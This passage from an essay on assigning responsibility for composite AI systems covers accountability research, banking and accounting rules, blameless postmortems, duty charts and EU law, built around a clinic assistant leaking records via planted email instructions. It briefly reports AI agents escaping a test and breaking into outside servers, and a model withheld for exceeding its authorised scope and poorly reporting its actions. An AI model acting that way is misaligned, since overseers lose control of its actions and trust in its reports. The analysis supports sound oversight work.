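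The reply is hard to test because, after any accident, a critic can say that the owner lacked some authority, information or time, and almost everyone does. To make it testable, a firm would have to write down beforehand what the owner could see and stop. If harm then occurred, investigators could compare the owner's actions with that record.

### How being answerable affects judgement

Psychologists have studied whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability often doesn't help. It makes people think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learn of it before forming an opinion, and when the person who will question them:

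- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- is interested in how they decided rather than only in the result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. An engineer whose manager obviously wants to ship on Friday may therefore judge the assistant safe enough, and one named as owner a month after release may spend more effort defending the design than testing it. These findings come mostly from laboratory tasks with students, so they are better evidence about how people reason than about how much harm a firm would avoid by naming an owner.

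Several experiments have compared judging people by how they make a decision with judging them by its results. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw asked business students to invest in one of two beers, told them that their choice had sold badly, and then let them divide more money between the two. Students who expected others to evaluate how they made the decision put less into the failing beer than those who expected others to evaluate the results. The bad result had made the second group keener to prove themselves right. An engineer who has spent months defending a connector could be reluctant to replace it for the same reason.

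Process accountability can lose its advantage when the outcome depends on how parts interact, as it often does in composite systems. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, gave people prediction tasks based on several clues. When each clue simply added to the answer, people who had to explain their process judged better than people who were held accountable for accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the answer depended on how the clues interacted, because having to explain their process had encouraged people to weigh the clues one at a time. An owner who must justify each line of a safety checklist may also consider the parts one at a time and miss an interaction like the one that caused the clinic's leak, where each part looked acceptable.

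Outcome accountability did better in a longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability or to none. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than those with no accountability. Forecasters judged on accuracy were more accurate than those judged on how they reasoned, but the latter shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters judged on both kept some of each advantage.

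The forecasters learned regularly whether they had been right, but an engineer who owns a rare, serious risk may go years without finding out. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, a careless owner has about a 90% chance of going five years without one, and during that time will look just like a careful owner. For such risks, the firm has little choice but to examine what the owner did. It can also get more outcomes to judge by running tests, such as having someone attack the clinic's assistant every month and recording how often patient data gets out.

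### Executives who must answer by name

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, is probably the clearest attempt by a government to fix diffusion of responsibility by naming people. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager must now have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped this before the regime began.

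In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on people's behaviour. The survey measured opinions, and the firms were giving them to their own regulator. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the regime's effects from those of everything else that had changed in banking since the financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority, which runs the regime jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority, interviewed people at banks for a stocktake in 2019. It found that senior managers understood their accountability, but that firms often couldn't explain what misconduct would look like in their own business.

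The regime began to cover insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms at the end of 2019, so researchers might have been able to compare complaints, rule breaches or losses at firms that joined early with those at firms that joined late. Banks differ from insurers in many ways, but this comparison would still be a stronger test than asking firms whether the regime works.

One enforcement case closely resembles the problem of composite AI systems. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. A sister company had built the platform and ran it with dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier adequately. Among other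 things, he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence, so he was not in a moral crumple zone. The engineers who ran the migration were closer to the failure, but the regulator fined Abarca, who was supposed to check, instead of them. TSB had a named owner with written personal responsibilities before the migration, and the failure still happened. One case can't show whether other owners prevented failures that nobody heard about.

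After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. Researchers have mostly measured how investors reacted and how companies' accounts changed.

In summer 2002, regulators ordered executives at large companies to make a one-off certification of their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors barely reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that share prices rose when the 42 banking groups under the same order certified. Perhaps a signature is more informative for a bank because outsiders find its accounts hard to read. Studies like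 these can isolate the effect of an announcement over a few days fairly well, but they measure investors' beliefs about the accounts, not whether executives checked them more carefully.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that, after the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives seem to have replaced a practice that could make their certification of the accounts false with one that could not. The study can't show that certification caused either change, because it compares the periods before and after a law that also created a new audit regulator and required tests of internal controls, at a time when scandals had caused widespread alarm.

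If certification did contribute, AI firms should expect something similar. An engineer who must sign that the assistant passed its security tests has a reason to make it pass, and could do so by choosing easier tests.

A signature also doesn't guarantee that the signer takes the blame. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. His ignorance was a defence, which is what the British commission had complained about.

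### Reporting without blame

People who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, and then nobody else learns of it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

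The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes, except in cases such as gross negligence. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, describes reports rising from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes can't have become 60 times as common, so controllers must have been hiding or ignoring most of them before the change. The figures don't show that flying became safer, which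 would depend on what managers did with the reports.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found a similar problem when it compared medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and closer working relationships had higher recorded error rates, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. An assistant who did not know the results then observed the units and found that nurses in some of them talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others feared punishment. The better-led units were probably reporting more errors rather than making more, though this is an interpretation of a correlation across only eight units. A firm that judges owners by the number of incidents in their area may likewise reward owners whose colleagues don't tell them about problems.

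In *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), Edmondson studied surgical teams at 16 hospitals that were learning a new heart operation. The teams that adopted it more successfully tended to have surgeons who remained in charge but told nurses and technicians that the operation depended on their observations. The study did not assign leadership styles at random, but it suggests that a team can have one clear leader without silencing everyone else.

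Software firms have adopted the same idea in the "blameless postmortem", a written review of an incident that assumes people acted reasonably given what they knew. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, argued that an engineer who fears punishment will leave out the details that explain a mistake, so it will happen again.

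GitLab, a company that hosts code, lost about six hours of customers' data in January 2017 after a tired engineer deleted files from the wrong database server and several backup methods turned out not to work. The company published a review that didn't name the engineer. By repeatedly asking why, it found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody owned them. One of its remedies was to assign an owner for keeping data safe.

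Blame-free reviews are compatible with named owners because the review examines what people did, while the owner is responsible for what happens next. GitLab's review produced a named owner. Google's published guidance on postmortems also combines the two, avoiding blame for the incident but giving each follow-up task an owner.

The usual objection to a no-blame approach is that it protects negligent people. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost pointed out that many hospital staff still failed to clean their hands years after hospitals had adopted this approach. They argued for penalizing staff who break a rule if it is well founded, staff know it, the hospital has made it easy to follow and somebody audits it fairly, because repeated failures under those conditions can't reasonably be blamed on the system.

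The Uber case supports both the objection and the approach it criticises. Streaming television while supervising the car broke a rule that operators learned in training, and the aviation scheme wouldn't have protected anyone who did that and caused a death. But Uber asked operators to report their own violations and each other's, while its official penalty for using a phone was dismissal. In practice, it fired nine of the 18 operators it caught between April 2017 and February 2018 and retrained the other nine. Operators therefore had good reason not to report themselves and couldn't predict what would happen if they did. After Uber removed the second person from the car, there was also no colleague to notice a violation.

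### Stopping a release at OpenAI

In an AI laboratory, an owner's authority matters most just before a release, when stopping is hardest. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives the release decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. This makes it fairly clear who decides, but that person also answers for the company's growth.

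Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, safety head Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported the actions it had taken.

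The stopped release is better evidence than a written policy, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. The case for stopping it also rested on measurable results and a comparison with a previous model. An engineer with only a suspicion about how two parts interact would find it harder to argue for stopping a release. One stopped release can't show how often OpenAI's leaders have overruled safety staff, since outsiders are less likely to hear about those decisions. It also doesn't show that having a named safety head led to the decision, because a committee could have acted on the same results.

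Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying a thorough investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

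The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. He says he was told that his way of communicating with METR was the reason for his dismissal. The letter maintains that internal policies were still being written during the investigation and that he tried to follow them.
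- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she had asked IT to remove this access, that IT failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive email by accident.

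Balesni also wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this and has not publicly detailed what each person did. The main factual dispute is whether the policies were clear at the time. The dated policies from that period and the investigation's findings could largely settle it.

If OpenAI's account is right, the case shows the consequences of mishandling confidential information, not of raising a concern. If the researchers are right, at least one of them lost his job because of how he performed a role the company had given him. Korbak was in effect the named owner of a boundary between two organisations, the kind of post that the Army and the Air Force lacked over Iraq. Someone in that post has to pass on information that one side would rather keep to itself, and cannot do so safely without knowing what the rules allow.

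The researchers fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They no longer work at OpenAI and haven't measured this effect, but their fear is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conduct to avoid. The letter asks OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

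In 2018 British banking regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had hired. Barclays had rules protecting whistleblowers, but they did not stop its own chief executive. A promise not to retaliate is more credible when someone outside the company can punish those who break it.

### When an owner seems to help

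The integrator behind the clinic's assistant would probably benefit from naming an owner for the approval step before anyone settles on a design. The owner should be an engineer who understands the application and can test it together with the model and connector. She should be able to delay the release herself, or at least take the question to a director who must answer in writing. The integrator should reduce her other work so she has time for this. The receptionist who clicks "send" should not be the owner, because she can only approve or refuse what the screen shows her.

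Whether a named owner prevents harm also depends on how the firm judges her. Someone who understands the system should ask how she looked for dangers and what she found, without revealing beforehand what they hope to hear, and should compare her answers with the results of staged attacks. The firm should not penalize her for reporting her own mistakes, but she should expect to lose her job if she knowingly fakes a test.

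The evidence for these conditions varies. Randomised experiments support the advice on how to question a named owner, but they took place in settings far from software. The evidence for protecting people who report mistakes comes from before-and-after figures and small comparative studies. The evidence for giving the owner authority comes mainly from accidents in which the person nearest the failure had too little of it. No evaluation of the banking or accounting rules compared the harm done by similar firms with and without named owners.

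A firm's records could help it judge whether its named owners can prevent harm. If none of them has delayed a release in several years, either the firm's products have been unusually safe or the owners lack the power to stop a release. If one of them did delay a release, her colleagues will have noticed what happened to her afterwards, and that may affect whether they would do the same.

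## Do codes, checklists and duty charts change engineers' work?

The integrator would have to spend money to give one engineer the time to test the clinic's assistant and the power to delay its release. It would be cheaper to circulate a code of ethics, add a checklist to the release process, publish a document on the model's limits or draw up a chart of duties. Firms adopt such schemes readily, partly because they don't have to change anyone's budget. The schemes set out what people should do, but they don't change who pays for a leak, and they often don't specify who has a given task.

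### A code of ethics

If an engineer's employer has assigned nobody to a risk, a professional code gives her a duty that doesn't depend on her job description. It may also give her grounds for refusing a manager's request. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, adopted a code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, nearly all the code's principles apply to every computing professional, including non-members. The society intends them as guidance for difficult decisions rather than rigid rules.

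McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and were shown a short version of it. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

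The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not.

With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. On the emissions question, the results are compatible with the code making professionals 13 percentage points less willing to cheat, or 24 points more willing. The comparison group had just read that their new employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. It also measured only what people said they would do after reading the code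 once. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. In a 1996 study of information systems employees, Harrington found that codes did little to prevent computer misuse and that people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. If that also holds for AI engineers, a code may do little to change the behavior of an engineer who already thinks the mail connector is someone else's job.

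News of a real scandal may have been more persuasive. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, so those students may already have been more interested in ethics. Still, the integrator could easily show its engineers an account of a real prompt-injection leak.

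Codes may be common because they are easy to adopt. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, describes a study of America's 1,000 largest companies in the 1990s, which found that most had ethics policies or codes but varied greatly in how far they implemented them. Codes can also be hard to apply. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier studies which found that ethical frameworks often lack practical guidance and so have limited influence on daily decisions.

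### Checklists

A checklist can prompt people to look at something they know about but might skip when busy. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. But in 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported no significant drop in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists. Both studies compared patients before and after the checklists were introduced, so other changes could have affected either result. Staff may also have used the lists differently, since a team can tick every box without stopping to talk.

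*Less is More* (Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports a closer test for software, in which 150 people reviewed code that contained security flaws. Most had at least three years' experience as professional developers. Explicitly asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a flaw. Also giving them a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in that code, brought no significant further improvement.

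This suggests that a short request to the right person can achieve most of what people hope a checklist will. However, each reviewer worked alone on a short task, with material that contained a flaw. At the integrator, a reviewer who sees only the application code might follow the same instruction carefully and still miss a danger from the connector's default settings.

Ethics checklists may prompt less attention if the people filling them in have no say over the design. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worked on teams that gave the paperwork to contractors who had no such say.

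### Documents that travel with a model

A model card could include information the integrator can't easily find out for itself, such as how often the model follows instructions planted in emails. This could prevent a leak only if the provider records the information and the integrator reads it and changes the application.

Many model cards omit the information an integrator would most need. *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but fewer than a fifth of the cards had a section on its limitations. Large providers also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan and colleagues, scored major developers on how much they disclosed about their models and how people use them. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though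 the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies.

Engineers seem to use documentation when it is good and close at hand. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) watched 23 people think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. Eleven had a datasheet, which described where the data came from and what its limits were. They opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The result is encouraging, but the group was small and the datasheet described a single dataset rather than a chain of products.

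There is less evidence from ordinary work. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads tended to increase. Developers may therefore prefer documented models, but downloads don't show whether anyone read about a model's limits or added an approval step because of them.

### What firms now do routinely

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies mostly described improvised efforts by individual enthusiasts. Those from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs, in-house procedures for testing whether a model treats groups unfairly, compulsory checklists and regular documentation. Some firms count good documentation towards an employee's performance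 targets. In one study, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

Staff often lack the means to do this work well. More than 120 of the papers found gaps in expertise or training, and more than 120 found that companies gave the work lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 described guidance that was too general for the product. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

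These counts show how often researchers reported a problem, not how many firms have it. But they fit the view that many engineers now know they have a duty but can't carry it out. Some firms in finance, recruitment and healthcare formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Start-ups found it harder than large companies to spare people for this work. Evaluators were also short of time because they often had to fit into schedules that product teams had set. Several studies recorded practitioners' fear that their work was turning into box-ticking.

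Deng and colleagues describe uncertainty about who should write documentation, standards that differ between teams, and difficulty keeping documents current while models change quickly. Documentation that a firm introduces to spread knowledge can therefore become another task that each team expects a different team to do.

The review can't show how much these schemes change products, because only two of its 161 papers used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Most covered older kinds of machine learning and few covered supply chains, so they provide little evidence about an assistant built from parts made by four organisations.

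### When a bad result changes nothing

Even a team that runs the right test may not act on the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of them integrators who built products on other companies' models. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

Sometimes the result was too vague to act on. A young Black woman found one team's chatbot patronising, although the team had not. The complaint was useful, but it didn't show whether the team should change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers. Precise results could be just as hard to act on. A product that scores 4.6 out of ten may have a fault in the prompt, the search for relevant documents, the model or a combination of them, and testing each possibility takes time.

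In other cases, nobody had decided what to do if the results were bad. One practitioner's team measured "groundedness", or how well a chatbot's answers were supported by the documents it was given. When the practitioner asked whether the team would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, no one answered. Another practitioner described evaluators reporting problems late in development and the team releasing the product anyway, promising to deal with the problems afterwards.

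A release checklist could hide a bad test result. If one item reads "test the assistant against planted instructions", the integrator's engineer can truthfully tick it after a test in which the assistant leaked records in three attempts out of ten. The item would be more useful if it also stated what result would stop the release and who would decide what to do next.

One interviewee had a promising way to narrow down the cause as well. He listed the outcomes his team wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, social media and conferences and didn't check their accounts against their products. The interviews can therefore show how results go unused, but not how often.

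### A chart of duties for the clinic

A responsibility assignment matrix is a table that matches tasks to people. Project managers often use a version called RACI, which records who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for seeing that it gets done, who must be consulted and who must be informed. Usually, only one party can be accountable for each task.

Suppose the volunteers behind the clinic's mail connector have added an optional list of approved addresses. If the list is empty, the assistant can send mail to anyone. The integrator and the clinic each fill in a chart, then combine their answers:

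| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the model follows planted instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Outside testers | Integrator |
| Make the connector obey the approved list | Volunteers | Volunteers | Integrator | Clinic |
| Fill in the approved list | Nobody yet | Integrator's answer: the clinic. Clinic's answer: the integrator | Clinic's doctors | Clinic's reception staff |
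| Keep test results out of the assistant's folders | Clinic's IT contractor | Clinic | Integrator | Clinic's doctors |
| Test the whole assistant after a model update | Nobody | Nobody | Model provider | Clinic |

Both answers in the disputed cell are reasonable. The integrator thinks the clinic should fill in the list because only the clinic knows which insurers and hospitals it writes to. The clinic expects a product sold to doctors to arrive with safe settings. Each leaves the task to the other, so the list stays empty and the planted instruction works.

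The chart shows the gap only because both parties filled it in. If the integrator had filled it in alone, the disputed cell would have read "clinic" and the row would have looked complete. Having the parties answer separately and compare is therefore better. Agreeing would also give them shared knowledge of who will act, which players in the volunteer's dilemma lack.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) developed a more detailed method, drawing on earlier work to identify duties that are "unassigned, duplicated, not communicated". The whole-assistant test in the last row is unassigned. A duty would be duplicated if the integrator and the clinic both edited the approved list and undid each other's changes. Communication would fail if the integrator agreed to test every model update but the provider never announced one.

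Ryan and colleagues applied their method to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe and to a system for predicting complications in people with diabetes. These examples show that engineers can use the method to describe responsibilities in real products, but not that teams who use it build safer ones. The Tempe analysis started with investigators' findings about what had gone wrong. A team working before an accident can only add rows for the tasks it thinks of, and an integrator that has never heard of hidden text in emails might leave out the approved list.

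### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud providers have long published charts of this kind, called shared responsibility models. Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, including its buildings and hardware, and leaves security "in" the cloud to customers. The boundary depends on the service. Customers must keep the operating system up to date on a bare virtual machine, but can leave that to the provider if they rent a managed database, where they still have to decide who can log in.

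A provider's duty chart helps by telling customers in advance which jobs the provider won't do, and it usually assigns each job to the party that can access the relevant part of the system. Microsoft has published such a chart for AI, which separates the platform that runs a model, the application built on it and how people use the application.

But customers may fail to do a job even when a chart assigns it to them. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter accounts that companies held with Snowflake, a cloud data firm. About 165 organisations may have been exposed. Snowflake said nobody had broken into its platform. The affected accounts had no second login check, such as a code from a phone, which customers were responsible for turning on.

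Snowflake later let customers' administrators require the second check for all their users, which gave customers more power to do their job. It also made the check the default for new accounts, which did part of that job for them. Revising the duty chart would have done neither. The clinic's connector could similarly be built to send no mail until somebody fills in the approved list. Neglecting that task would then make the product inconvenient rather than dangerous.

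One episode doesn't prove that shared responsibility models fail, because news reports didn't cover the customers who read the chart and secured their accounts. Nobody seems to have tested whether customers who receive a chart like this secure their accounts better than those who don't.

### Layered proposals for language models

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, propose a similar division for applications built on language models, based on a review of 122 studies. It has four layers, each with parties who must answer for it:

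- **Model:** the provider, and anyone who trains the model further, record which version is in use and what it learned from.
- **Application:** the developer and the organisation using the product set limits on outputs and keep logs.
- **Human review:** the organisation using the product and a qualified professional check outputs, with authority to overrule them.
- **Governance:** the organisation using the product audits it, handles incidents and offers redress to people it has harmed.

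Within this structure, every override, settings change and approval should be traceable to a named individual, which is more demanding than a chart that names only companies. However, the application layer lists two accountable parties, the developer and the organisation using the product. In the clinic's case these are the integrator and the clinic, which each left the approved list to the other. They would still have to decide between themselves who handles the list.

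Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down at the boundary between the application and the model, because a clinic has no authority over a model provider. The clinic can only choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on regulators.

The framework also assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't yet cover assistants that send mail themselves. For those assistants, Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest requiring approval before an action, limiting the number of actions, and providing ways to interrupt or reverse them. Approval matters most for the clinic because nobody can reliably recall an email that has reached a stranger. The researchers present the framework as a synthesis of earlier research and have not tested it.

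Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a responsibility matrix on real systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An outside assessor finds the people who fill each role, uses the matrix to decide what to ask them, examines the data and code, and recommends improvements. An assessor who interviews both the integrator and the clinic could notice that each expects the other to fill in the approved list.

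The researchers piloted the process on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the process was usable and could identify problems. But they ran both pilots themselves, and the company had already stopped using the document tool, so that pilot could not show whether the product would improve.

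Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, but most such tools have less. An earlier review found that about two-thirds offered not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Small experiments have tested how codes, security checklists and datasheets affect what people choose or notice, but duty charts and layered frameworks have had no comparable test. Kim and colleagues say that testing their process would involve a randomised study, lasting years, of whether AI systems improve more under it than under other approaches or a firm's usual practice.

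## Do legal duties on companies reach their engineers?

A duty chart binds only the parties that agree to it. If the integrator and the clinic each insist that the other should fill in the list of approved addresses, a law can assign the task to one of them and penalise that party for not doing it. But most technology laws bind companies rather than the people inside them, unlike Britain's regime for senior bankers. An engineer at the integrator still has to write the approval step, and she may never have heard of the law that requires it.

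### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. Most of these duties fall on the system's "provider", which in the Act means whoever puts the finished system on the market under their own name. The provider of the clinic's assistant is the integrator, not the company that trained the model.

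Another party can take over this role. The legal text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An email assistant is probably not high-risk. But suppose the clinic sets it to rank messages from emergency patients by urgency. The clinic would then probably become the provider, and the parties would owe the following:

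- The clinic would have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- The integrator would have to give the clinic documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes.
- The model provider would have to agree in writing with the clinic on the information, technical access and help it will supply.
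- The volunteers would owe nothing, because the Act exempts open-source tools from the written agreement.

The duty to disclose failure modes, which lawmakers spelled out in 2026, is a direct response to the problem that no team sees the whole system. But the integrator can escape it by clearly stating that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A clinic that overlooked this restriction would have all of a provider's duties and no right under that rule to the integrator's help. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, also notes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

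None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines for technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026, those bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. The delay matters to engineers because the standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements they can test.

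Whatever the risk of the final product, makers of general-purpose models must already give integrators documentation on what a model can do and where it falls short. The Act's list of required contents doesn't specifically include how often a model obeys planted instructions. A separate code of practice deals with severe risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that companies must assign for such risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are unusually close to the named owner with real authority described in earlier sections, though a leak at one clinic would hardly count as a severe risk.

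### Liability for defective software

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even when they were not at fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly extends this to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany's new rules take effect that day (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), but Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

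The directive would not normally help the patients whose test results leaked. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not a breach of privacy alone. A patient might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness.

It would matter more if the planted instruction made the assistant delete an urgent test result and a patient became seriously ill because treatment started late:

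| Party | What the patient could claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Integrator | Full compensation if the assistant was defective, even if the fault lay in the volunteers' connector |
| Model provider | Full compensation if the model was defective and made the assistant defective, unless the provider proves that the integrator's design was to blame |
| Volunteers | Nothing, if they supplied the connector outside any commercial activity |
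| Clinic | Nothing, unless it had substantially modified the assistant; a claim for medical negligence might still succeed |

Several provisions suit composite systems. A court must consider how a product will foreseeably behave alongside others, so the integrator could not defend the application by testing it in isolation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company must then rebut this. If two companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can recover full compensation from either. A warning does not make a defective product safe, and a company cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person.

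Contracts may still affect how the companies share the cost of compensation. An integrator that has compensated a patient can seek money from the model provider, but only as national law allows. If a court enforced a liability cap like the one in Anthropic's terms, the integrator could still bear most of the loss. The directive also allows an integrator to waive such claims against a small software supplier by contract.

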